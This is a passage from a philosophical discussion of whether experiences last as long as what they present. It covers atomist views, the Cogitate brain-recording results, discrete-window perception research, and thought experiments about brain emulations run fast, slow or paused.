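A defender of inheritance can say that all this happens before experience begins, and that the person then experiences the flash and the press one after the other, in the adjusted order. Viera answers that the mechanism already explains the order people perceive, so experience doesn't need to replay it in an extra stage. This makes the extra stage less attractive but doesn't rule it out, and the model of the mechanism could itself be wrong. The inheritance principle covers every temporal property that experience presents, so one real exception would refute it even if durations match for very short tones. That match would support only a restricted claim about duration within a single sense.

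### How a series of atoms could seem to flow

An atomist also has to explain why experience seems to flow if it consists of separate acts, each presenting the last moment or so. Lee (2017) offers an explanation in *Explaining away temporal flow*, which discusses a book by Simon Prosser. People must constantly update their memories, their view of what is happening now, and their expectations. They may notice this change in their own minds and mistake it for a movement of time itself. Lee leaves open whether they notice only that the update has occurred or are aware of it as it occurs. If they are aware of it as it occurs, an atomist would need atoms that present a stretch of the person's own mental life.

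Torrengo (2024), in *Temporal Experience*, develops a different atomist theory, on which we experience our own position in time as undivided and feel that experience constantly renews itself. Lee's atoms present an interval containing earlier and later events, whereas Torrengo explains the experience of motion through mental events that present virtually instantaneous movement. Torrengo's theory is less likely to conflict with the inheritance principle, because an experience of an almost instantaneous change could be about as brief as the change itself.

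Torrengo explains succession separately, through what he calls an overarching phenomenology, and warns against overstating how continuous experience seems. He thinks the feeling that time passes comes from a modification of experience that doesn't represent anything. Prosser also believes that an experience can concern a single moment and still present motion at that moment. Builes and Impagnatiello go further than Lee and hold that basic experiences are instantaneous.

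### An inner length for experience

Talk of flow suggests that experience might flow at different rates, which we could state only if we had a measure of how much experience goes by in a second of clock time. Some philosophers think that each stretch of experience has an intrinsic felt length that provides this measure. Lee calls this length a phenomenal metric and says that Dainton explicitly accepts it or something close to it. Lee defines it as a part of what an experience is like that belongs to whole stretches of experience, measures them at least roughly, and has to do with how long they feel.

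An inner measure could solve some of the inheritance principle's worst problems. Let i(A) be the inner length of the experience of an event A. An extensional theorist can require inner length to equal presented duration, i(A) = p(A), and let clock duration, d(A), vary freely. If the rock climber experiences her one-second fall as lasting ten seconds, her experience has an inner length of ten seconds and a clock duration of one, so none of it has to occur after she lands. Similarly, an experience of an oddball could be long by the inner measure without delaying the experience of whatever comes next. For a person whose brain runs at double speed during an hour of pain, i is two hours and d is one hour, which seems to explain why the person would choose the other session.

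However, the rescued principle is no longer about clock time. It also needs an account of inner length that doesn't just restate how long events seem to last. If "an inner length of ten seconds" meant only "an experience that presents ten seconds", the principle would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how experience is structured.

### Why Lee rejects inner length

If a person's stream of consciousness has a single inner measure, anything that stretches one part of the stream should stretch everything the person experiences at the same time. Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*. They presented an unexpected visual stimulus, or oddball, together with a sound or a flickering light. The oddball seemed to last longer than it did, but the pitch of the sound and the frequency of the flicker seemed unchanged.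 If all experience had stretched by a fifth, for example, a light that flickered ten times a second should have seemed to flicker about eight times a second. Lee's draft describes the oddball as a sound, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The result for pitch is weaker evidence than the result for flicker. We distinguish tones partly by which region of the inner ear vibrates most, and stretching an experience might not affect that. But Viera's evidence about eye movements supports the same conclusion, because these movements shorten the apparent duration of visual events without affecting perceived rhythms or rates.

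Other findings suggest that the senses share a clock. *Shortening of Subjective Visual Intervals Followed by Repetitive Stimulation* (2011) reports that a visual interval seemed shorter when a flickering light followed it, even on the other side of the visual field, and that a fluttering sound had the same effect. The paper presents this as support for a single central timer. The experiment doesn't show that experience in general shrinks, because the flicker came after the interval had ended. The result fits the atomic view quite well, since a later atom could present the interval as shorter than an earlier one did.

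A believer in inner length could say that vision, hearing and perhaps individual features within each sense have separate inner measures. Lee compares this to replacing one sheet of stretchable rubber with a fabric of interwoven pieces, and asks how many pieces there are. The question is awkward, but brain mechanisms may supply an answer. A greater difficulty is that a person's whole experience during an hour would no longer have a single length, which is what made the inner measure useful for comparing two sessions of pain.

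Lee also argues that inner length has no place in the atomic view. On that view, each atom presents a sense of duration, and a long series of atoms has no felt length of its own. This argument is only as strong as the case for atoms. A defender of inner length might reply that we could still measure how much information experience contains per second, and use that in place of felt length. Someone whose experience contains twice as much information per second would then live through twice as much inner time.

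Lee considers several ways of measuring information. One depends on how improbable the experienced scene was beforehand. Another counts the symbols the brain uses to represent the scene, or the yes-or-no questions needed to specify it. We could also measure the finest detail in time or space that a person can distinguish, or count the noticeable events that the brain could use to estimate how much time has passed.

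Several everyday facts count against all these proposals. Hearing picks up finer detail in time than vision does, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Taking off your glasses reduces the detail you see, and closing your eyes reduces it much more, but neither makes time seem to speed up. Most of these measures also apply only to perception, although a person could surely have a sense of duration with only thoughts, mental images and pains.

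Lee's more general objection is that felt length might not consist of the flow of information, even if the brain uses that flow to tell the time. An hourglass measures time by the movement of sand, but an hour is not an amount of sand. A creature with rich experiences but no mechanism for tracking time would have experiences full of information and no sense of how long anything lasts. Another creature might time events with a dedicated clock that takes no account of information. Density of information is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a sense of duration. Lee makes an exception for fine discrimination in time, which requires perceiving time, but rejects it as a measure for other reasons, such as the comparison between vision and hearing.

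Lee thinks that if the brain does count the information it processes during an event, a sense of duration would rest on the final total and so would be an atomic experience. The objection succeeds against using density to explain how long experiences feel. One can still use density to measure how much experience a person has, without claiming that the person feels the difference as a difference in length. Lee accepts that richer experience may be worth having for its own sake.

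### Quickly and Slowly

If experiences have no inner length, it is harder to say what it would mean for time to pass at different rates for two people. Lee imagines two subjects, Quickly and Slowly, whose senses both work properly. Slowly's experience of a one-second event is like Quickly's experience of a two-second event, and the same holds for other durations and for rates of change. Events seem fast to Quickly and slow to Slowly, perhaps because Slowly's internal clock runs faster. A hummingbird and a human might differ in this way without either misperceiving anything.

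Someone who believes in inner length can say that Slowly has more inner time per second. Lee says instead that the same events cause different atoms in the two subjects, so a half-second tone produces atoms in Slowly and Quickly that present it differently. In the draft, Lee suggests that each subject might perceive how an event's length relates to the rate of some process inside them. Lee is more cautious in the 2017 chapter. As Phillips summarises it, Lee finds serious difficulties in accounts of this kind, and it remains a puzzle how the two experiences could differ if neither is an illusion.

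Suppose that Quickly and Slowly each feel a pain of constant intensity for five minutes by the clock, and that the pain feels the same to both at every moment. Slowly may have more thoughts during that time and a stronger sense that the pain has gone on for a long time, but these are separate from the pain. If a long experience has no felt character beyond that of its moments, the two pains do not differ in themselves, even though time passes much faster for Quickly. Lee calls this conclusion paradoxical because we would ordinarily think that Slowly suffers more.

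The same reasoning applies to two pains in one ordinary person. Each moment t of a five-minute pain can be matched with moment 3t of a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity, so every moment of one has an exact counterpart in the other. Lee concludes that if clock duration makes no difference to what an experience is like, there is no intrinsic experiential difference between the two pains.

According to Lee, replacing the moments with atoms that each last a millisecond doesn't help. If the atoms followed one another without overlap, we could count 300,000 of them in five minutes and 900,000 in fifteen. But Lee pictures them overlapping so closely that they form something like a continuous series, which has no natural count. The paradox about a single person therefore depends partly on the claim that experience doesn't come in separate frames.

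Lee also argues that people do not feel, at any moment, the rate at which they get through experiences. This is a reply to the suggestion that Slowly feels time passing slowly at each moment, so that the moments differ after all. Lee supports the reply with an example about films, which assigns them to the wrong viewers by the definitions above. In the corrected version, Slowly watches a one-hour film while Quickly watches the same film slowed down to two hours. Their experiences can match throughout, with each moment t for Slowly matching the moment 2t for Quickly, yet Quickly takes twice as long to have them. Even a believer in inner length should agree that this rate is not felt at any moment, since it depends partly on clock time.

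Lee assumes here that the short experiences in a series determine what the whole series is like. Chuard (2022), in *Experiential holism in time*, calls this kind of claim "atomism", but says that the properties of the whole depend on both its parts and the relations between them. On Chuard's version, the temporal relations between the moments of a fifteen-minute pain differ from those in a five-minute pain, because the moments are further apart. An atomist could therefore say that the longer pain differs as a whole, even though no moment of it feels different. Lee's conclusion about one person requires the extra claim that this difference doesn't affect what the pain is like.

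That answer doesn't help with Quickly and Slowly, whose pains last equally long by the clock. An extensional theorist without an inner measure has the same problem. Phillips could say that Slowly experiences the pain as lasting through more thoughts than Quickly does, but this is again a relation between the pain and something else, and only inner length would make the two pains differ in themselves.

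### What Lee's view costs

Lee accepts the paradox and proposes that a long experience has felt length only in retrospect. It felt long if it later seems, or would seem, to have been long. Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense in several ways. If a doctor told you that you would suffer badly, but that a drug would then make the pain seem to have been very short, you would hardly be reassured. Some anaesthetics reportedly let patients feel pain but stop them from remembering it, and people find that disturbing because they think the pain matters even if it is forgotten.

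A pain's length in retrospect can also change, seeming long a minute afterwards and short the next day. A very intense pain might leave someone too disoriented to have any impression of its length. Lee sees no way to avoid either consequence and accepts both.

Lee can say what these later impressions could be of, if not inner length. Quickly and Slowly also have different impressions of how long a tone or a thunderstorm lasts, and nobody thinks a thunderstorm has a felt length of its own. Whatever they perceive about the storm, such as its length relative to some process in their brains, they could also perceive about a pain. This answer is less secure than it was in 2013, because Lee later found difficulties with relations of this kind.

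The biggest problem for this view is how to add up pleasure and pain. In a 1997 paper, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring the pleasure or pain in an episode by integrating its intensity over clock time. For a constant pain, this means multiplying its intensity by how long it lasts. Lee thinks that most people, on reflection, would rather use subjective duration, so that an hour of pain in a brain running at double speed counts as two hours. But if experiences have no inner length, there is no intrinsic subjective duration to use. Lee says this may leave our preferences about long and short pains without a basis. That would be a serious problem for hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, and for almost every other theory of what makes a life go well, because these also give pleasure and pain some weight.

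Lee once thought these consequences were bad enough to reject the view, but later came to think that introspection never directly reveals an intrinsic difference between five minutes of pain and an hour of it. We assume the difference as part of a natural theory, which could be wrong. This is a fair point about what people can observe in themselves, but the belief that an hour of pain contains more pain than five minutes is far more secure than any premise in the argument from trace integration.

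An atomist can keep that belief by measuring pain in clock time. Mogensen, who borrows Lee's method of matching moments, thinks a two-second pain is worse than a one-second pain that matches it at every point, because it lasts twice as long. But on this measure, Quickly and Slowly have equal amounts of pain, and the person with the accelerated brain has no reason to prefer one hour to the other.

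## What brain recordings show about how long an experience lasts

An atomist who measures pain by the clock has to know when an experience starts and stops, as does anyone who wants to test the inheritance principle directly. Introspection is little help, since people tend to answer questions about the timing of their experience by describing the timing of events. Neuroscientists can time brain activity to within milliseconds, so they could measure how long an experience lasts if they knew which activity it depends on and if it lasts as long as that activity.

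### Images shown for three lengths of time

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, ran the largest relevant experiment, which tested two theories of consciousness against each other. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

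According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think the network responsible is mainly in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the brain. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

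Of the 256 participants, 120 were scanned with functional MRI, which follows slow changes in blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and followed by a blank screen. They had to spot particular images, such as one face and one object. The main analysis of duration used images from categories that didn't matter to the task at the time, so that preparing a response would not affect the results.

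Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would actively maintain information about an image for as long as the person experienced it. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared and another after it vanished. They expected the brain to store the information between the bursts without detectable activity.

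Both predictions are compatible with the inheritance principle. Workspace theorists think that brief events in the brain can support a continuous experience, which runs from one burst to the next, just as a door stays locked from the moment someone locks it until someone unlocks it. If the bursts came 0.4 seconds after a one-second image appeared and 0.4 seconds after it disappeared, the experience would run from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the image appeared, and so would last one second.

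### What the electrodes recorded

The electrodes gave the clearest results on timing. Of 657 in posterior areas, 194 responded to the images, and at 25 of these the activity lasted about as long as the image stayed on the screen. Twelve of the 25, mostly in early visual areas, did this for every kind of image, and the other 13 for particular kinds, usually faces. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 followed the duration, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared.

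The researchers also trained a computer program to tell from the recordings whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With posterior recordings, it was right in more than 95 per cent of cases for roughly as long as the image lasted. With prefrontal recordings, it was right in about 70 per cent of cases, and only over a period of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A further search found one electrode that responded at both the beginning and the end, though earlier than workspace theorists had predicted. The same methods detected paired responses in visual areas, so the analysis could find them. The lack of the predicted pattern is a problem for workspace theorists, because the participants surely noticed the images vanish. It also means the recordings contain no frontal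 event that could mark the end of the experience, so nobody can use the theory to calculate how long the experience lasted from these recordings.

The results were also a problem for integrated information theorists, who had predicted sustained synchronised activity between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces and objects. The synchrony was brief. They also had difficulty with the direction in which a face was turned, which a program could identify from the posterior electrodes with about 95 per cent accuracy. In a separate analysis of how information persists over time, the information about direction was weak and faded after half a second. A person looking at a left-facing face for 1.5 seconds presumably sees it facing left the whole time. If so, that part of the experience outlasted the signal that this analysis could follow, so the length of a recorded signal may not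 match the length of the experience.

Integrated information theorists took the sustained posterior activity as support for their theory, but conceded that their prediction about synchrony had failed. Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that the recordings confirmed a brief ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears, however long the image stays. That window is wider than the one in the agreed predictions, and emphasizing the first burst doesn't explain why the second was missing.

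Later work mostly supports this contrast between the back and front of the brain. A 2026 review of recordings from inside the skull, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, concludes that sustained activity in the lower temporal lobe follows the course of visual experience when images are easy to see. Frontal activity is usually brief and tied to the start of the image, and there is only anecdotal evidence that it responds at the end. The review suggests that some exceptions occur because people are holding an image in memory to report it.

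Workspace theorists may no longer expect only brief activity. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of the two theories in monkeys and mice. In this version, workspace theory implies that researchers should be able to detect information about a stimulus for as long as the animal consciously perceives it, but it makes no strong prediction about what happens when the stimulus ends. Another 2026 paper, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argues that the more important lesson of the 2025 results is about the measurements rather than the theories.

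### How much sustained activity would prove

If the sustained posterior activity does underlie the experience of a face, the inheritance principle and Lee's atomic view both fit this well. Atomists agree that someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds goes on seeing it for 1.5 seconds, through a series of short experiences that each need some brain activity. They deny only that the experience of the face as having lasted 1.5 seconds must itself take 1.5 seconds. It could be a short experience near the end of the series.

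The Cogitate experiment cannot separate these possibilities, partly because it compared brain activity with how long each image was on the screen. The inheritance principle concerns how long the image seemed to last, which participants were not asked to judge. The two durations usually agree, so a better test would use an illusion in which they differ. In the oddball experiment, a red circle shown for 800 milliseconds seemed to last as long as black circles shown for 1,050. If the brain activity underlying the experience lasted equally long for red and black circles, that would support the relative-duration version. If the activity instead lasted as long as each circle was on the screen, its defenders would have to say that the experience depended on some other activity, or that the circles did not really seem to last equally long.

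Even a match in that experiment wouldn't show that the circle seems long because the activity is long. *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* gives two conditions that a property of a brain process must meet to carry the content of an experience. The property must change when the content changes, and it must be able to affect later processing, including the processing behind people's reports. The brain's greyness meets neither condition, so it can't explain how anyone sees grey. Duration could meet them, since 200 milliseconds of activity can have different effects from 100. But to show that it does, experimenters would have to find later stages of processing that respond to the length of the activity.

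Brief activity is also hard to interpret. Suppose all the brain activity underlying the sight of a face lasted 300 milliseconds, whether the face seemed to last half a second or a second and a half. If both experiences also lasted only 300 milliseconds, this would refute both duration versions of the principle. But workspace theorists have a reason to deny that they did, because their theory holds that the experience continues after the burst of activity ends. We can't tell from recordings alone whether they are right, because the dispute is about whether the experience depends on the brain's active or silent state.

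### Percepts in windows of 450 milliseconds

Some psychologists think that experience itself updates only a few times a second. Their evidence comes mainly from what people can and cannot report. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019) describes a display in which a vertical line is followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side. Each line lasts 20 milliseconds, and people see two streams of lines moving apart. If the lower half of the first line is shifted slightly left or right, the whole stream seems to have that shift, although the other lines are straight.

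When a later line had the opposite shift, the two shifts cancelled, and people could not report either one separately even when they knew about the display and tried to. This happened to every observer when the shifts were 290 milliseconds apart, but at 450 milliseconds about half could report the first shift.

The most informative trials had three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, with the middle one opposite to the others. The first and second cancelled, but people could still report the third, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain continuously combined features from the last few hundred milliseconds, the second and third should have cancelled too. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain instead combines features in separate windows of time, the first of which opens when the display begins. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) review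 other long-lasting effects of this kind in *All in Good Time* and conclude that long periods of continuous unconscious processing come before each conscious percept.

If this is right, posterior activity could represent a feature before the person experiences it. People never experience the first shift by itself, but it must leave some trace in the brain, because it can cancel a shift 330 milliseconds later. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use long-lasting effects of later stimuli on earlier ones to argue against theories that explain consciousness of a feature by adequate processing in sensory areas. Their argument also weakens the assumption that sustained activity in the Cogitate recordings was experience throughout.

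People could still be conscious between updates. Mogensen points out that experience might work like a liquid crystal screen, which keeps showing one picture until it changes to the next. Sudden changes in what someone experiences would then leave no gaps in their consciousness. Mogensen criticises the 2020 review for writing as though its evidence showed such gaps. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski had already acknowledged in *Time Slices* (2016) that experiments can't determine whether a percept persists until the next one or exists only for a moment.

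That paper nevertheless directly contradicts the absolute-duration version. On its model, the brain unconsciously analyses a stimulus for up to 400 milliseconds and then makes all its features conscious together, including its duration. If a green line appears for 50 milliseconds, the brain labels it "50 ms" much as it labels it "green", but the perception itself does not last 50 milliseconds.

The conflict with inheritance remains whether or not percepts persist. Suppose one flash seems to last 50 milliseconds and another 100, and each percept stays in consciousness for 450 milliseconds until the next update. The two experiences last equally long, although one flash seems twice as long as the other, so the relative-duration version of inheritance fails. It also fails if both percepts are momentary. The conflict comes from the idea that duration is a label. The shifted-line results support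 that idea only indirectly, because they show how the brain combines positions, not how it represents lengths of time.

Centanino, Fortunato and Bueti (2026), in *Neuronal populations across the cortex underlie discrete, categorical, and subjective representations*, provide more direct evidence. They scanned participants with a powerful MRI scanner while the participants sorted brief visual stimuli by duration. In parietal and premotor areas, different groups of neurons responded most strongly to different durations, and together the groups covered every duration tested. The brain could therefore represent how long something lasted by which neurons respond, rather than by how long they respond.

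In some frontal areas and the anterior insula, the neurons instead preferred durations near the average. Their preferences were related to where each person drew the line between short and long, which suggests that at least some of the activity reflected how long people judged a duration to be. A defender of inheritance could accept that the brain uses labels when people judge or compare durations, and still hold that the experience being judged lasts as long as it seems to.

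### Felt time in a single state of the brain

Renzo Comolatti, Matteo Grasso and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, separate felt time even further from the time the brain takes. In *Why does time feel the way it does?* they try to explain how a single brief brain state could feel like a flow of successive moments.

Their model is a row of seven units, from *a* to *g*, each of which is either on or off. Incoming sounds pass along a separate delay line that drives the row. A new sound first switches on *g*, then *f* about 30 milliseconds later, and so on down to *a*. If *d* and *g* are both on, one sound has just arrived and another arrived three steps, or about 90 milliseconds, earlier. Each state of the row lasts about 30 milliseconds but contains a complete record of about 210 milliseconds, because the row covers seven steps of 30 milliseconds.

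A record of this kind is not yet an experience of time, because someone would have to know how to read it. The proposed explanation depends on how the units affect one another. Each unit connects strongly to the neighbour on one side and weakly to the neighbour on the other. As a result, the causes of any group of units are shifted slightly towards the end of the row where sounds arrive, and its effects are shifted towards the end where sounds disappear, which gives the group a direction. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 have effects that can't be reduced to those of their parts, and many of these overlap or contain one another.

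According to the theory, a person experiences this pattern of causes and effects as a short present flowing from now towards a moment ago. Each group that fits the pattern corresponds to a moment. A moment's duration is the number of smallest moments it includes, so a moment that includes three feels longer than a moment that includes one, though both belong to the same 30-millisecond state.

On this account, experience does not have to unfold with its content. This conflicts with the order version, because a single state presents two sounds as successive without containing an experience of the first followed by one of the second. It also conflicts with the relative-duration version, because the longer and shorter moments exist for the same length of time. Finally, it conflicts with the absolute-duration version, because an experience that presents 210 milliseconds can last only 30, a seventh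 of what that version requires.

Tononi was also one of the theorists whose predictions the Cogitate Consortium tested, and his prediction of sustained activity is consistent with his account of felt time. While someone looks at a face for 1.5 seconds, the posterior cortex could pass through fifty states of 30 milliseconds, each supporting a new experience of the face. The activity would last 1.5 seconds, as predicted, although no single experience would. On this account of felt time, Tononi's theory is incompatible with inheritance, even though it did better at predicting sustained activity. Workspace theory predicted brief bursts, but it is compatible with an experience lasting as long as the image.

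The account of felt time is still largely conjecture. It relies on integrated information theory as a whole, and that theory's prediction about sustained synchrony failed. The 210-millisecond figure is an assumption made for convenience. Little is known about whether the brain contains such rows or where they might be, though parts of the auditory cortex are one suggestion.

The proposal makes testable predictions. People with longer rows should experience a longer present. Artificially activating neurons near one end of a row should make a person hear a sound as happening now, and activating those near the other end should make it seem slightly earlier. If experimenters activated both ends at the same time and the person heard two sounds in succession, the order of the activations could not explain the order of the sounds. A defender of the order version would again have to assume an extra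 stage in which the two experiences occur one after the other.

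## What the principle predicts for emulations run fast, slow or unevenly

When experimenters alter one process in a brain, they also alter how it fits with the others, which makes any effect on experience hard to interpret. In 2013 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a simpler case, Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. A sung word that would last a second here takes half a second there, and the listeners' ears, brains and watches also run at double speed.

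Peacocke presented the case in an *Analysis* symposium on David Chalmers's book *The Character of Consciousness*. According to Phillips, Peacocke used it to argue that the inhabitants would experience durations differently from us. Chalmers's reply, *The Contents of Consciousness* (2013), was sympathetic to the view that experience represents relative rather than absolute times. Phillips takes the same side. He imagines Oscar on Earth and his counterpart, Fast Oscar, on Speeded-Up Earth, and thinks they would be aware of duration in exactly the same way. If "Jude" seems to Oscar to last twice as long as "Hey", and as long as four words of silent thought, it seems so to Fast Oscar too.

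Peacocke's view that we perceive durations without units suggests one reason to disagree. Suppose Oscar correctly hears a word that lasts a second, and Fast Oscar correctly hears one that lasts half a second. Their experiences present different durations, although each man would call his word one second long. This fits the inheritance principle, because each man's experience lasts as long as the word he hears. But the two men's brains go through the same states, so neither could tell the difference by reflecting on his experience.

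In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, Chalmers discusses a similar case about size, Brad Thompson's Doubled Earth, which is like our planet except that everything on it is twice as big. An inhabitant looks at a ruler and calls it a metre long, though it is two metres long by our measure. Chalmers finds it overwhelmingly plausible that this person is under no illusion, and plausible that the ruler looks to them just as a one-metre ruler looks to us. He concludes that an experience represents whatever size normally causes it. He extends this view to time, and mentions sped-up people for whom "one second" refers to half a second. On this view, the two Oscars can have experiences that feel the same but represent different durations.

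Chalmers admits that quantum mechanics and the fixed speed of light rule out an exact copy of Earth at twice the size. Speeded-Up Earth has a similar problem, since light would have to travel twice as fast. An emulation with simulated surroundings avoids this problem because the computer simulates the singer, the air and the listener's brain together, and faster hardware runs through the same steps in less time without any change in the laws of nature.

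### Four claims that cannot all be true

The dispute about Speeded-Up Earth matters for inheritance because the following claims conflict:

1. If an experience presents an event as lasting a certain time, the experience lasts that long by the clock.
2. Experience presents absolute durations, such as one second.
3. A sped-up emulation's experiences present the same durations as the original person's.
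4. A sped-up emulation's experiences take less clock time than the original person's.

The first three claims together imply that the emulation's experience of a one-second note lasts as long as the original person's, which contradicts the fourth.

We can restore consistency by giving up any one of the claims. Lee gives up inheritance, and Phillips denies that experience presents absolute durations. We could also deny, as Peacocke's verdict on Speeded-Up Earth suggests, that the emulation's experiences present the same durations as the original's. This last option is ambiguous on Chalmers's account, because two experiences could feel the same but represent different lengths of clock time.

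The claim that the emulation's experiences take less clock time is the hardest to give up. At a speed factor of 1,000, a computer simulates an hour of listening to music in 3.6 seconds. If the experience still lasted an hour, more than 59 minutes of it would remain when the computer finished, and someone could switch off or destroy the computer without cutting the experience short. The falling climber raises the same problem, but with much less of the experience left over. Anyone who thinks that an experience is a physical process, or has the same timing as one, must deny that the experience could outlast the simulation.

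### One tune on six runs

The four claims concern only absolute duration. To test all three versions of the principle, suppose an emulation listens to a simulated tune of three notes: C for 0.5 seconds, D for 1 second and E for 0.5 seconds. The computer simulates the brain and its surroundings together in 1-millisecond steps, so the notes take 500, 1,000 and 500 steps.

We assume that the emulation is conscious and that the notes seem to last 0.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds on every run. For simplicity, we ignore any delay between a note and the experience of it. A step run at speed factor *s* takes 1/*s* milliseconds of clock time. The clock duration of the experience of a note is the total clock time of the steps during which the emulation hears it.

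| Run | Clock time for hearing C, D and E | Order | Relative duration | Absolute duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor 1 | 0.5 s, 1 s, 0.5 s | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Speed factor 1,000 | 0.5 ms, 1 ms, 0.5 ms | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Speed factor 1/100 | 50 s, 100 s, 50 s | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Change from 1,000 to 1 after C | 0.5 ms, 1 s, 0.5 s | Holds | Fails | Fails for C |
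| Speed factor 1, with an hour's pause during D | 0.5 s, 1 s plus the pause, 0.5 s | Holds | Fails if the pause counts | Fails for D if the pause counts |
| Speed factor 1, with stored segments rerun in the order D, C, E | 0.5 s, 1 s, 0.5 s | Fails | Holds | Holds |

A uniform change of speed, however extreme, violates only the absolute-duration version, because the ratios between durations stay the same. At a speed factor of 1,000, hearing D takes a millisecond, but that is still twice as long as hearing C.

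Uniform runs also limit what an extensional theorist can say about the shortest experiences. On Phillips's account, the basic facts about human experience concern stretches of about half a second. If this were a minimum in clock time, the shortest experience of an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would cover 500 simulated seconds. The whole tune would be over in two milliseconds, far too soon for any experience of C followed by D. An extensional theorist who thinks that the fast emulation hears the tune as the slow one does must therefore measure the minimum by the amount of processing, which agrees with the clock-time measure for a brain running at its normal speed.

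### Is a pause part of the experience?

Suppose a technician stops the computer halfway through D and starts it again an hour later from exactly the same state. The emulation notices nothing and hears one steady note. An hour and a second pass between when it starts hearing D and when it stops hearing it, but the computer runs for only one second of that time.

We measure other interrupted activities both with and without the pause. If two players adjourn a chess game overnight, we can say that it took four hours or that it lasted until the next day. If the pause counts, hearing D lasts an hour and a second, which is 7,202 times as long as hearing C, and the relative-duration version fails badly. If the pause doesn't count, hearing D lasts one second and every version holds.

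The choice depends partly on whether a stored state can sustain consciousness. During the pause, the memory chips still contain a complete description of the emulation's brain. If consciousness can keep its content between updates, as Mogensen suggests, the stored state might be enough. The emulation could then spend the hour conscious of a single moment of D, and the pause would be part of the experience. If an experience requires the brain's state to keep changing, the emulation is unconscious during the pause, and a defender of inheritance has a good reason to leave the pause out.

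However, the defender can't leave out all of the computer's idle time. Computers often finish a calculation early and wait. Suppose the hardware calculates each one-millisecond step in a microsecond, then waits 999 microseconds so that the emulation keeps pace with a living brain. The computer then spends only a millisecond of the second working on D. If waiting never counted, the absolute-duration version would fail even for this emulation, which hears a one-second note in exactly one second by the clock.

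Leaving out idle time would help the relative-duration version, though. Suppose the same computer runs without waiting during C, at a speed factor of 1,000, and then adds a wait to every later step, which lowers the speed factor to 1. It works for 0.5, 1 and 0.5 milliseconds on the three notes, which are the right proportions. But if the programmers slow the emulation down by moving it to hardware that needs a full millisecond for each step, the working times are 0.5 milliseconds, 1 second and 0.5 seconds, and the proportions are wrong. The emulation passes through the same states at the same speeds in both cases, so it is hard to believe that the length of its experience depends on how the programmers slowed it down.

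A defender could instead count short waits that are part of the machine's ordinary working and exclude interruptions from outside. Similarly, we count the rest between contractions as part of a heartbeat, but we don't say that a heart is still beating an hour after it stops. This is a sensible way to treat the technician's pause, but many cases fall in between. A computer might serve a thousand emulations in turn, giving each a millisecond of every second. We could describe each emulation as running slowly, or as running at full speed for one millisecond and then being interrupted for the other 999. The durations of its experiences would depend on which description is right, and we couldn't tell that from how the tune sounds.

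### Speeds that change during the tune

A change of speed is a more serious problem for Phillips than any constant speed. When the speed factor drops from 1,000 to 1 after C, the relative-duration version fails too, because C and E seem equally long although hearing E takes a thousand times as long.

Phillips leaves open whether experience presents the exact ratio between two durations or something less precise, such as which is longer. The less precise option helps with C and D, because D seems longer than C and takes longer to hear, but not with C and E, which seem equal. It also fails for C and D if the speed factor rises from 1 to 1,000 after C, because D would then seem longer than C even though hearing D takes 1 millisecond and hearing C takes 500.

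Phillips could limit the principle to comparisons between each note and the thoughts that accompany it. At four words of silent speech a second, the emulation thinks two words during C, four during D and two during E. The computer always runs the thoughts and the notes at the same speed, so each note takes as much clock time as its accompanying thoughts, and the restricted principle holds however unevenly the computer runs. But it would no longer cover Phillips's simplest example of perceiving duration, which is hearing that two tones, one soon after the other, last the same time.

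Lee could also measure experiences by thought. Hearing C and hearing E would then last equally long, because each lasts for two words. This restores the right ratios, but it replaces clock duration with something very like the inner measure he rejects.

Phillips credits Lee with pointing out that cases in which someone speeds up gradually while staying conscious need more careful consideration. Oscar and Fast Oscar are different people, so neither has an experience that compares their two lives, but a gradual change takes place within one stream of consciousness. Imagine that an emulation hears 600 notes in a row, each of which seems to last a second, while its speed factor rises smoothly from 1 to about 1,000, doubling every 60 notes. Each note takes about 1.2 per cent less time to hear than the one before. By the end, a note takes about a millisecond to hear but seems as long as the others.

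In one respect, this case is easier for Phillips than a sudden change. If experience presents only rough comparisons between neighbouring events, an error of 1.2 per cent may not matter. The emulation compares the 600th note with the first only by remembering the first, and the inheritance principle doesn't apply to judgements from memory.

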